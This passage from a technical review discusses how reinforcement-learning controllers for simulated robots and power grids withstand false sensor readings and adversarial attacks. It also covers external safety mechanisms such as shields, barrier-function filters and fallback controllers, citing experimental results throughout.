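The tests used simulated robots and video games. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an attacker could shift each normalised reading by up to 0.075. The score under attack was the average over 50 episodes of the most damaging of five attacks. Hopper's score fell from 3,168 to 733 after ordinary training and from 3,523 to 1,403 after training with the penalty. The penalty helped a simulated humanoid more. Its score fell from 5,271 to 884 after ordinary training, but only from 6,624 to 6,074 with the penalty.

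Stronger attacks soon lowered such scores. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues trained the adversary by reinforcement learning. Its action is the false reading, and its reward is the negative of the controller's reward, so it can plan over many steps. The penalised policy for the four-legged robot had scored 3,412 under a strong attack from the 2020 work, but scored only 2,511 under the learned adversary. Zhang and colleagues then trained the controller against this adversary, alternately improving each while holding the other fixed.

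They got their best results by combining this alternation with the penalty and an LSTM. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, ordinary training scored 7,117 with correct readings and −660 under the worst attack. The penalty alone raised the score under attack to 3,028 but roughly halved the score with correct readings, to 3,632. The combination scored 4,806 under attack and recovered most of the loss with correct readings, scoring 6,157.

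A designer can also build the limit into the network. A function is Lipschitz with constant K if its output changes by at most K times the change in its input. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses a network with K = 1 to score each action. If every input changes by at most ε, each score also changes by at most ε, so the best action's lead over any other shrinks by at most 2ε. A lead of 0.4 therefore guarantees the same choice for any ε below 0.2.

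The Lipschitz network learns from an ordinary policy's decisions in 100,000 game states, and a second training term widens the chosen action's lead over the alternatives. In the game RoadRunner, an attack that shifted each pixel by up to 5/255 reduced an ordinary policy's score from 43,390 to 0, while the Lipschitz network scored 43,697 without the attack and 40,905 with it. The network guarantees that small input changes won't alter its action, whether that action is right or wrong. At a traffic signal, this insensitivity could make the controller ignore a small but real change in the queue.

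### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Much of the apparent progress depends on how hard testers attack the agents. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) retrained five earlier methods and added their own, Advis. They tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, whereas earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. The table gives the score with correct readings, then the lowest score under attack.

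| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on changes in the action (2020) | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial: minimises an upper limit on the training loss under false readings | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| Learned adversary that picks the reading (2021) | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| Learned adversary that picks an action to provoke | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
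| WocaR-RL: an extra network estimates worst-case reward | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis: reweights ordinary training runs to estimate worst-case reward | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, four of the six methods lose more than 80% of their score. In 2020 the penalised policy kept a score of 2,468 on a version of this task. The simulator and the code have changed since then, so the extra attackers don't explain the whole gap. Andam and colleagues tested each method separately, so they didn't test the 2021 combination with an LSTM. Advis has the best worst-case score on all three robots, in a test its own developers designed, but it has the lowest clean score on Hopper and still loses more than half its score on Walker2d.

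The number of attackers matters because the strongest attack settings against one policy often fail against another. An average over attackers can also hide severe failures. In one comparison by Andam and colleagues, the agent with the best average performance nearly collapsed under a few of the attacks, while another agent never came that close to collapse.

A mathematical guarantee would make the search for attackers unnecessary, but current methods guarantee little. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) add random noise to the readings so that a small false shift is hard to distinguish from the noise. They then calculate how far such a shift can reduce the reward. In one version of the method, a shift of twice the noise's standard deviation can change the probability of an outcome by up to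 68 percentage points. A policy with an average reward of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 may therefore be guaranteed only about 0.22.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated moon landing, a balancing pole and a machine-replacement problem. In their derivation, they assumed that only the first reading of an episode is false, reasoning that its effects carry through to later decisions. A frozen detector, however, gives one false reading after another. They found that training a policy to be more cautious raised the guarantee at first and then lowered it, because a very cautious policy collects too little reward.

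Guarantees from Lipschitz constants have a different weakness. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) calculates an upper limit on a policy's sensitivity from the sizes of its network's weights and proves that removing weights cannot raise this limit, but the limit can be far above the true sensitivity. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) gets tighter limits with much less computation but leaves their use in reinforcement learning to future work. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), engineers have used such constraints on humanoid robots mainly to stop jerky movement.

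### Acting in short sequences

An easier remedy from imitation learning is to have the policy choose several actions at a time, so that it uses fewer sensor readings. This can help if the system is stable when left alone and the policy's own responses make errors grow.

Suppose a deviation shrinks to 0.8 of its size at each step if nothing acts on it, but a badly trained policy adds 0.35 times the deviation it observes. If the policy acts on a new reading at every step, the deviation grows by 15% a step and is 16 times as large after 20 steps. If it instead plans four actions at once and wrongly predicts that each will halve the deviation, it plans to add 0.35, 0.175, 0.0875 and 0.044 times the starting deviation. The true deviation then goes from 1 to 1.15, 1.10, 0.96 and 0.81. With a new reading and plan every four steps, 36% of the original deviation is left after 20 steps.

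*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves a general version of this result. The policy only has to be stable under its predicted dynamics, even if the real dynamics differ. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. In the theory, planning several actions and carrying out only the first does not help. However, in experiments by Lazzati and colleagues, single actions chosen from an old observation worked at least as well as chunks, which complicates this explanation.

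The same choice delays the response to new readings. A policy that acts in chunks of four actions uses only one reading in four. If a real disturbance appears just after a reading the policy uses, the response comes three steps late. In a system where deviations grow by 20% a step, the disturbance is by then 73% larger. A momentary glitch has a three in four chance of falling on an unused reading, but if it falls on a used one, it spoils four actions instead of one. Chunks are therefore better suited to a robot arm whose motors already hold it steady than to a grid close to its limits.

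### Faults that nobody drew

This kind of training protects against the faults its designers chose, up to the size they assumed. The attackers in the robot tests could shift a normalised reading by 0.05 to 0.15, while a frozen vehicle detector can be wrong by the whole length of a rush-hour queue. Even the Lipschitz network's score in the game Freeway fell from 33.9 to 27.2 when the permitted pixel shift reached 20/255. Most natural sensor faults are not tailored to a policy by an attacker, and Nie and colleagues also cite work by Korkmaz which found that adversarially trained policies may remain sensitive to such perturbations.

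The penalty's effect on performance with clean data varies, so a designer has to measure it on the actual system. The penalty halved HalfCheetah's clean score in the 2021 tests but raised the humanoid's by a quarter in 2020, perhaps because smoother policies suit some tasks.

People who trust training reply that the range of faults used in training can be widened to include frozen sensors, slow drift and several failures at once. Engineers can also add every fault they meet in service and retrain. Researchers have already trained traffic-signal controllers with failing detectors. This is a good answer where other sensors or the recent past still reveal the true state. But if the only sensor is frozen at 0 from the start, it gives the same reading for deviations of 0.1 and −0.1, which need opposite actions, so no amount of training can teach the controller which action to take.

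Retraining also comes after the first failure, and only if someone noticed that failure and recorded enough to reproduce it. The new policy then needs new tests, because the attacks that worked best against the old policy may be weak against the new one. Testing six methods took Andam and colleagues about 8,300 processor-hours for each simulated robot.

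## The view that safety must come from outside the learned controller

An agent that survives every attack in a test could still fail against the next one. Similarly, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent penalised for every unsafe action in training may still choose one later, even when it acts on the best knowledge it has. People who want safety to come from outside therefore accept no training result as proof of safety. They let the learned policy propose actions but limit them with a short rule or a small model, which engineers can analyse far more thoroughly than a large network.

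### A cost budget alongside the reward

Constrained reinforcement learning is the design closest to ordinary training. Each step produces a cost as well as a reward, and the policy should

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the budget. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, describe a voltage controller whose cost is the sum of max(|v − 1| − 0.05, 0) over all nodes. Here v is the voltage in per unit, meaning as a fraction of its nominal value. A node costs nothing between 0.95 and 1.05, and 0.01 at 1.06.

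The most common algorithm in power systems, Lagrangian relaxation, puts a price λ on the cost and adjusts it during training:

1. The policy runs in the simulator, and the algorithm records the reward and the cost.
2. The algorithm changes the policy to increase J_R − λ(J_C − d).
3. If the cost was over budget, λ rises. If it was under budget, λ falls, but never below zero.
4. The process repeats with the new policy and the new price.

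Once training ends, nothing checks individual actions, so this design barely counts as protection from outside. The budget also limits only an average. If it allows one minute a day outside the voltage band, a controller can stay inside the band for 999 days, spend 1,000 minutes outside it on the next day, and meet the budget exactly. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) rejects this formulation for safety-critical systems because it permits rare catastrophic failures.

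Safety-oriented training can still reduce violations a great deal. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), a learned controller that reconfigures a grid's connections cut the monthly voltage violation ratio from between 0.015 and 0.043 to below 0.005. The baseline was no intervention, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the safety part of the training.

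### Shields computed from a model

A shield checks every action while the system runs. Its designers do most of the work beforehand:

1. They write a finite model of the system, with its states, the controller's actions and everything the environment might do in response.
2. They mark the states that break the safety rule as unsafe.
3. Software works backwards from these. It marks a state as dangerous if, whatever the controller does, the environment can force the system into an unsafe or dangerous state.
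4. It repeats step 3 until it finds no more dangerous states. The states that are left form the winning region.
5. In operation, the shield permits only actions that keep the system in the winning region, whatever the environment does.

The shield can limit the policy to a list of permitted actions, or it can check each action the policy selects and replace those that aren't permitted.

The system from the four-fault example, x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t), shows why the software has to repeat step 3. Suppose the safety rule requires x to stay between −2 and 2, and the actuator can push by at most 0.3. From x = 1.95, even the strongest correction gives 1.2 × 1.95 − 0.3 = 2.04, which breaks the rule. Every state above about 1.92 is dangerous in the same way. States above about 1.85 are then dangerous too, because they lead to states above 1.92, and each repetition moves the boundary further down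 towards 1.5. At x = 1.6 the system still obeys the rule, but no action can prevent it from breaking the rule later. The shield therefore keeps x from rising above 1.5. At x = 1.4 it permits only corrections between −0.18 and −0.3.

A shield that assumes the worst case can forbid almost every action, so some shields use probabilities instead. They permit an action if the controller could still keep the risk of an unsafe state over the next h steps within a threshold. The total risk can still exceed that threshold if the controller keeps taking risky actions. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps, at each of which one action carries a 10% risk and another carries none. A shield with a 10% threshold permits the risky action at every step, because the controller could take the safe one at all remaining steps. A policy that takes the risky action every time fails with probability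 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

### Barrier-function filters

Voltages and vehicle positions vary continuously, so a finite list of states is only an approximation. A barrier-function filter works with the continuous values. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety margin h may shrink, but the permitted rate falls as the state nears the edge and reaches zero there. In each control cycle, the filter finds the action closest to the policy's proposal that meets this condition.

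For an upper voltage limit of 1.05, h can be the margin 1.05 − v. Suppose this margin may shrink by at most a fifth per step, and each unit of control action raises the voltage by 0.01. At v = 1.03 the margin is 0.02, so it must be at least 0.016 after the next step, which means the voltage may rise to at most 1.034. If the policy outputs 1.5 units, which would raise the voltage to 1.045, the filter reduces the action to 0.4 units.

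The "barrier function method" in Su and colleagues' review adds to the training objective a penalty that grows without limit near the boundary. It does not check the finished policy's actions, so it is weaker than a method that does.

### Switching to a fallback controller

A designer can have a simpler controller replace the learned one when safety is at risk, rather than correct single actions. The designer first works out the set of states from which the simpler controller can keep the system safe. In operation, a monitor predicts the state that each proposed action would lead to and allows the action if that state is in the safe set. Otherwise the simpler controller takes over and keeps control until the system is well inside the set, so that control does not switch back and forth.

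A weak fallback has to take over early, while the deviation is still small. In the running example, a fallback that could push by only 0.15 would hold deviations of up to 0.75, half the limit for the full correction.

Grids already have simple protection of this sort. Relays disconnect part of the load when the frequency falls too low, regardless of what a learned controller outputs. *Smart Grid Security* (Maiti and Dey, 2024) lists settings for a 60 Hz grid in which relays disconnect 5% of the load at 59.3 Hz and larger shares at 58.9 and 58.3 Hz.

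### What each design guarantees

| Design | Effect on the policy's actions in operation | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained reinforcement learning | None | Average cost stays within the budget | Training succeeds, and the real system matches the simulator |
| Shield with a worst-case model | Blocks or replaces an action | No unsafe state, ever | Correct model and state; a start inside the winning region |
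| Shield with probabilities | Blocks or replaces an action | A low-risk way to continue exists after each permitted action | The same, with correct probabilities |
| Barrier-function filter | Changes an action as little as possible | The state stays in the safe set | Correct model; correct state, or a known limit on its error; a permitted action always exists |
| Fallback switch | Replaces the controller | The state stays where the fallback can hold it | Correct state; a switch in time; a fallback that works |

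Su and colleagues count shields among the methods that can enforce hard constraints, but warn that even these methods may allow brief violations if the real grid differs from the model. They recommend adding external checks, a fallback or wider operating margins, regardless of which learning method engineers choose.

### When the check reads the faulty sensor

In four of the five rows, the check depends on having the correct state, or at least a limit on the error, so a designer has to ask where the check gets its information.

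A traffic signal's conflict monitor passes this test. It is a separate device in the signal cabinet that measures the voltage on the lamp circuits. If two conflicting movements have a green light at once, it switches the junction to flashing lights. A broken vehicle detector cannot affect it, because it does not use the vehicle detectors. But if a detector wrongly reports an empty side street and the policy never gives that street a green light, no lamps conflict, so the monitor does nothing. A rule that every approach must get a green light at least once every two minutes would catch this fault, and it needs only a clock and the lamp circuits.

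A voltage filter that reads the policy's own faulty sensor fails the test. Suppose the true voltage is 1.06 but the sensor reads 1.03. The filter calculates a margin of 0.02 below the 1.05 limit, although the true voltage is already above it. It then permits the 0.4 units from the earlier example, which raises the true voltage to 1.064. If the policy's commands keep raising the voltage, the reading approaches 1.05 and the true voltage approaches 1.08.

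Replacing the neural network with a simple rule doesn't solve this problem. *Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks* (2026) analyses droop control, a fixed rule by which inverters adjust their output according to the measured voltage. False measurements can still drive the true voltages out of their safe range. Formal verification doesn't solve the problem either. Maiti and Dey trained a network to trigger a grid's existing protection sooner during an attack, and used reachability analysis to check that its outputs could not lead to unsafe operation. But the network relies on power-flow sensors on the lines, including some that their assumed attacker can falsify.

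Some fallbacks need less live data. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) mentions a scheme that calculates its set-points from historical and forecast data and switches to local settings when the data are compromised. A second sensor can also provide independence, unless it shares a power supply or communication link with the first.

### Margins for sensor error

If the filter has to use an imperfect sensor, a margin can cover errors up to a known size. With an upper voltage limit of 1.05 and a possible reading error of 0.01, the filter must enforce 1.04, because a reading of 1.04 could mean a true voltage of 1.05. The lower limit rises from 0.95 to 0.96 for the same reason. The usable band shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, and with a possible error of 0.05 it shrinks to the single value 1.00. The margin covers only the error the designer assumed, so if the sensor reads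 0.03 too low, a filter that enforces 1.04 still permits a true voltage of 1.07.

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) built such a margin into the barrier condition. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. The size of the margin is hard to choose. According to *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), very strong settings make the controller react violently to tiny changes in the state.

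*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compared several filters on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past an obstacle. Each setting had 1,000 runs, and the error in the estimated state was constant within each run. The larger errors were up to three times the size of the smaller ones.

| Filter | Unsafe runs, smaller errors | Unsafe runs, larger errors | Time to goal, larger errors |
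|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.9% | 4.33 s |
| Standard barrier filter | 0.1% | 17.7% | 4.50 s |
| Fixed extra margin, strong setting | 0% | 3.8% | 4.54 s |
| Action must be safe for every possible state | 0% | 0% (2% ran out of time) | 4.68 s |
| Worst case for the system's own motion only | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s |
| Margin supplied by a neural network | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s |

The first two rows show that even a filter reading the wrong state is much better than no filter. But its failures rise steeply as the error grows, and a designer who tested it only with the smaller errors would have seen one unsafe run in a thousand.

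The filter in the fourth row can hesitate in front of an obstacle, because passing on the left may be safe from one possible position and passing on the right from another. Rober and colleagues' own filters, in the last two rows, avoid this by calculating the action's effect from the estimated state. The faster of the two again relies on a neural network and has no formal guarantee.

They also tested this learned margin on a four-legged robot whose position estimate was off by 15 centimetres to one side and lagged by up to 18% of the distance travelled. The standard filter avoided collisions in seven of ten trials, and the new one in all ten. Ten successes in ten trials are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in four. In both experiments, the new filters were given an error limit that covered the actual error, and nobody can supply such a limit for a fault they did not foresee.

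Shields can allow for wrong readings in a similar way. The shield in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) turns each reading into a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, and permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), Scarbro and Mangal also use the history of readings and actions. They use labelled data to estimate a range for how often each state produces each reading, then work out which probabilities of being in each state fit the history.

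In Scarbro and Mangal's obstacle-avoidance task, 50 states produce only three different readings. A shield that used single estimates instead of ranges failed in 16% of runs and got stuck, blocking every action, in 52%. With ranges, the shield failed in 6% of runs but got stuck in 80%, so the share of runs that finished safely fell from 32% to 14%. In a pole-balancing task, where the readings almost identified the state, all the shields they could run did about equally well and none got stuck.

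Their guarantee also weakens as the number of steps grows. If each permitted action is safe with probability at least β, and a safe action always keeps the system in the safe set, the chance of staying there for H steps is at least βᴴ. For β = 0.95 and 25 steps, this lower bound is only 28%. The guarantee holds only if the sensor's true error rates lie within the estimated ranges, so it does not cover a camera that gets dirty after the engineers collect their data.

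### Objections and replies

A shield needs a model of the system, but many engineers turn to reinforcement learning because they lack a good one. Könighofer and colleagues reply that the model can leave out everything that doesn't affect safety, such as a drone's destination, and that current methods can handle billions of states, though they concede that real applications may need far more. A model can also suddenly become wrong. If a power line trips, for example, a shield built for the grid as it was may permit an action that overloads the changed grid.

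*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a safety filter that needs no model of the system. The filter was tested on a double integrator, an object whose acceleration the controller sets, and kept the state within limits when noise made the unfiltered commands unsafe. Because a double integrator is so simple, this result is little evidence of how the filter would perform on a grid with thousands of nodes.

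Oh and colleagues answer another criticism, that outside limits reduce performance, by proving that they need not. Their argument treats the filter as part of the environment. A perfect filter changes only unsafe actions, replacing them with safe ones. The best safe policy therefore passes through it unaltered, and no filtered policy can do better. This means that training with the filter in place can find a policy as good as any safe one. In their robot simulations, filtered agents had no safety violations during training and ended up performing at least as well as unfiltered ones.

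The proof applies only to a filter that has access to the true state and blocks an action only if it would leave the largest possible safe set. A voltage filter that enforces a limit of 1.04 to allow for sensor error does not meet this condition, because it also blocks some safe actions. The effect of such caution on performance varies. In the quadrotor test, the learned margin added only 0.06 seconds to a 4.5-second flight. In a package-delivery simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, a shield that allowed no risk forced the drone into a long detour and lowered its final reward. With shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk, the drone learned faster and earned a higher reward than with no shield.

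A shield cannot guarantee safety when no safe action exists, as at x = 1.6 in the running example. A sensor fault can bring the system to such a state unnoticed, and the guarantee still does not apply when the sensor recovers. For these states, Könighofer and colleagues suggest a predefined emergency action, such as braking or landing, or the least dangerous action available. On a grid, that could mean disconnecting some customers to keep power on for the rest. These actions limit the damage but do not guarantee safety.

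Handover can cause harm too. Oh and colleagues cite studies in which a policy trained without its filter kept proposing unsafe actions, and the filter's repeated corrections made the system oscillate. Training the policy with the filter in place can prevent this. Switching fully to another controller also takes time, especially if the fallback is a person. If nobody controls the running example for three steps, a deviation of 0.9 grows to 1.56, too large for even the full correction to contain. The designer can allow for the delay by starting the switch at 0.86, or by leaving the shielded policy in control until the fallback is ready. Both remedies require knowing the deviation when the handover begins, and a sensor fault may make that measurement wrong.

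## Power grids: does a wrong measurement lead to wider failure?

Researchers have trained policies for most of the decisions in running a grid. A voltage controller changes the set-points of generators and inverters or the tap positions of transformers, and a frequency controller matches generation to demand. A topology controller switches lines on and off, or reconnects them inside a substation, to reroute power. In an emergency, a policy can choose which customers to disconnect to keep the rest of the grid running.

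As far as public descriptions show, nearly all of these policies in 2026 run in simulation or advise human operators. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes the nearest thing to an exception, a prototype voltage controller in the control centre of the Jiangsu power company in eastern China. The prototype exchanged data with the company's energy management system every five minutes and calculated its corrections in under 20 milliseconds. Its developers verified it with numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid. These studies are weaker evidence than a record of equipment carrying out its commands without an operator's approval.

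*Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposed a self-improving voltage controller called Grid Mind. In 2024, Shi, Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work for the grid operator ISO New England, still called practical deployment "nascent" in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*.

Most current projects keep a person in charge. The European research project AI4REALNET (2026) aims for learned agents to give control rooms fast recommendations while humans remain accountable. A talk in the September programme of LF Energy (2026), an open-source foundation, presented agents trained on a benchmark network to suggest how to reroute power after a fault. The Austrian funding agency FFG (2026) lists a topology tool as a research prototype that is not ready for control rooms. NESO, Britain's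 system operator, counted 13 transmission operators with partly developed topology tools in operation, but the count was not limited to tools that use learned policies. Some automated systems act without human approval. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes AI that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings, though this controls demand and not the network itself.

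The experiments below therefore come from simulators, and the two real blackouts at the end involved people and conventional automation.

### An error that waits for a fault

Operators run a grid so that it can survive the loss of any single line, generator or transformer. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) states that flows, voltages and frequency must stay within their limits both before and after any one such loss. Staying within limits after a loss prevents cascades, in which each failure overloads or disables the next part of the grid. A wrong measurement can lead to a breach of this second requirement without anyone noticing.

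Suppose three equal lines carry power to a city, and each can safely carry 100 MW. A controller holds the total at 200 MW because two lines could carry that much if the third failed. If all the meters read 20% low, the controller still holds the metered total at 200 MW, but the true total is 250 MW.

| | True flow, correct meters | True flow, meters 20% low | What the low meters show |
|---|---|---|---|
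| Total | 200 MW | 250 MW | 200 MW |
| Each of three lines | 67 MW | 83 MW | 67 MW |
| Each of two lines after a fault | 100 MW | 125 MW | 100 MW |

At 83 MW a line, nothing is overloaded and no alarm sounds. Then an ordinary fault, such as a lightning strike, takes one line out of service. The other two carry 125 MW each, but the faulty meters show 100 MW a line, which is exactly the limit. Their protective relays disconnect them, and the city loses all 250 MW. With correct meters, the same fault would not have cut off anyone.

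Unlike the runaway deviations in the four-fault example, this failure does not get worse when the controller repeats its decision. The error only removes the spare capacity needed for the next event. If each line fails once a year on average, a metering error that lasts a week coincides with a line failure only about 6% of the time. The other 94% of such errors do no damage, and an engineer could easily take them as proof that the controller tolerates bad meters. A test that falsified the meter readings but never removed a line would support the same wrong conclusion.

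Control rooms defend against this with a state estimator, software that finds the grid state that best fits all the measurements and flags readings that don't fit. If only one line's meter read low, the measured power entering a substation would not match the measured power leaving it. When all three read low by the same fraction, their readings are consistent, and the estimator needs a correct meter elsewhere, such as at a power station, to detect the missing 50 MW. A margin would also work, as it did for the voltage filter. If the controller held the metered total at 160 MW, the true total would be 200 MW and the grid could withstand the loss of a line. But the margin would leave a fifth of the secure capacity unused whenever the meters were right.

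### False readings in simulated control rooms

In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) gave false readings to two kinds of grid controller. The three voltage controllers set the output of generators and batteries on a toy grid with 6 buses and a standard test grid with 39. A bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect. Two of these controllers were learned policies, one trained with PPO and the other with a related algorithm, A2C. The third was a model predictive controller, which chooses actions by solving an optimisation problem on a simplified model of the grid.

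Each controller ran 200 test cases with correct readings, with random noise, and with targeted changes that pushed its action as far as possible from the normal one. Both the noise and the targeted changes were limited to 5% on a normalised scale. The reward is a penalty for energy losses, overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits, so a number closer to zero is better.

| Controller | Correct readings | Random noise | Targeted changes |
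|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 6 buses | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| A2C, 6 buses | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| Model predictive, 6 buses | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| PPO, 39 buses | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| A2C, 39 buses | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |
| Model predictive, 39 buses | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |

Random noise did far less harm than targeted changes of the same size, except to the PPO policy on the small grid, where it did more than half as much. On the larger grid, PPO performed slightly better with noise than without it. This is probably chance, since results varied widely between cases (the −15.44 figure has a standard deviation of 12.5). Targeted changes harmed the model predictive controller much less than the learned policies, though its performance still fell somewhat on the larger grid.

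These penalties correspond to physical problems on the grid. In another test on the small grid, false readings aimed at one line led the PPO policy to charge a battery during peak demand, and the line was overloaded for more than 8 hours out of 24. The readings stayed false throughout, so the test doesn't show whether the overload would have continued once they were correct again.

The second kind of controller switched the grid's topology. Chen and colleagues tested one in the simulator from Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions in which an agent must keep a grid running for as long as possible while demand changes and lines go out of service. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews the rounds held from 2019 to 2023. In Chen and colleagues' tests, random noise lowered the agent's average reward from 202 to 169, and targeted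 changes lowered it to 42. Average survival fell from 17.9 steps to 14.4 with noise and 4.9 with targeted changes. At five minutes a step, targeted changes cut survival from about an hour and a half to 24 minutes.

The survival figures should be treated with some caution. This agent was already weak, since competition winners survive for hundreds of steps. The published standard deviation for the noisy runs is 495 steps, but 200 survival times that average 14.4 steps cannot have a standard deviation above about 204, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. The rewards still rank the three conditions in the same order as the survival times. Chen and colleagues also found that the agent's estimated values for the best few actions were almost equal. This likely explains its sensitivity, because a slight change in the readings could change which action ranked first.

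Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested faults closer to those of real meters. They ran an existing topology agent on a simulated 14-bus grid for up to four weeks (8,064 five-minute steps) and altered only the readings, not the grid. At each step there was a fixed chance that one more reading would go wrong. A fifth of these faults set the reading to zero, and the rest multiplied it by a random factor. Faults lasted half an hour on average.

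When each step had a 20% chance of a new fault, slightly more than one reading was wrong at any time, and the agent survived about 95% as long as it did with correct readings. Reward and survival mostly stayed above 90% until a new fault began at every step. The agent took more actions to earn the same reward, and on a real grid, unnecessary switching costs money.

Targeted changes of up to 10% at every step also did little damage. They altered fewer than 2 actions per 1,000 steps, and survival stayed above 90%. Chen and colleagues' agent collapsed under changes half that size, so a result for one agent is poor evidence about another, even in the same simulator. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning did much more damage, altering 53 actions per 1,000 steps and cutting reward, survival and reward per action to below 30% of normal. It could also replace a few readings outright, so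 its success came partly from larger errors and not only from better timing.

Tjhay and colleagues also tracked how far the grid's true state strayed from the course it would have taken with correct readings. In one episode under the learned adversary, it strayed a long way but returned after about 20 steps, or 100 minutes. A smaller departure later in the same episode took about 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours, to correct. The agent recovered both times, but the size of the initial departure did not predict how long the grid would stay weakened. The three-line example shows why a long recovery is dangerous even if nothing fails during it.

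### Random noise and persistent error

The random faults in these tests were temporary. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) compared temporary noise with a persistent error. They simulated a year of future demand, with many more solar panels, electric cars and heat pumps, on the layout of a real neighbourhood grid in northern Germany. The controller could measure and adjust only 10% of the buses. A classifier first decided whether the readings indicated a violation of voltage or line limits. If they did, a learned policy chose how much generation or consumption to cut.

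With correct readings, the controller reduced the total size of the violations by 98.9%. With random noise as large as the meters' manufacturers allow for, the reduction was 98.8%. Hoppe and colleagues also trained a controller on a slightly wrong model of the grid, in which the electrical properties of each line were off by a random amount, typically 5%. On the true grid, this controller reduced violations by only 79.6%, and 301 of the original 726 cases still had one. The classifier missed 9.2% of the violations, up from 0.3%. The wrong model tended to predict higher minimum voltages than the true grid had, so the controller cut too little or did nothing.

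The first comparison is too limited to show that measurement errors hardly matter. The noise was drawn anew each time, whereas meters that always read 20% low would produce a persistent error, more like the wrong model. Each case was also a separate operating point, so an uncorrected violation could not spread to other lines.

Shi and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they trained voltage controllers on a model of a 200-bus grid with errors of up to 20% in the impedance of every line. When tested on the correct model, the controllers did almost as well as possible. The partial view in the German experiment may explain the difference, because a controller with data from only a tenth of the grid depends on its model for the rest. Shi and colleagues also trained a controller on a simplified version of ISO New England's own network model and tested it on ten combinations of line outages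 that were not in its training. It corrected the voltage violations in one step in each of 5,000 test scenarios. However, those outage tests changed only the grid, not the accuracy of the readings.

### Agents that lose a line

A cascade needs a second event. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) supplied one by using an adversary that disconnects lines in the simulated grid, at most once every 50 steps. In the terms used earlier, this is a changed world rather than a false reading, because the adversary leaves the readings alone and the agent has to deal with a disconnection it sees correctly.

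The best agents of 2020 coped badly when an adversary cut power lines. The winner of one L2RPN competition, built at the Korean institute KAIST, kept a grid of 36 substations running for 738 of 864 steps on average. When an adversary cut lines at random, it lasted 55 steps. An adversary that had learned which lines to cut reduced this to 35. Performing well in normal operation did not protect an agent from attacks. In a comparison on one grid, the KAIST agent survived for 790 steps without attacks and the third-placed agent for 451. Under an adversary trained against the KAIST agent, the KAIST agent survived for 18 steps and the third-placed agent for 98.

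Pan and colleagues then retrained the KAIST agent while an adversary cut lines. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout, out of a maximum of 864 (three days).

| Line cuts during training | No cuts in the test | Random cuts | Random cuts, mostly of heavily loaded lines | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
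| Random, mostly of heavily loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned adversary | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

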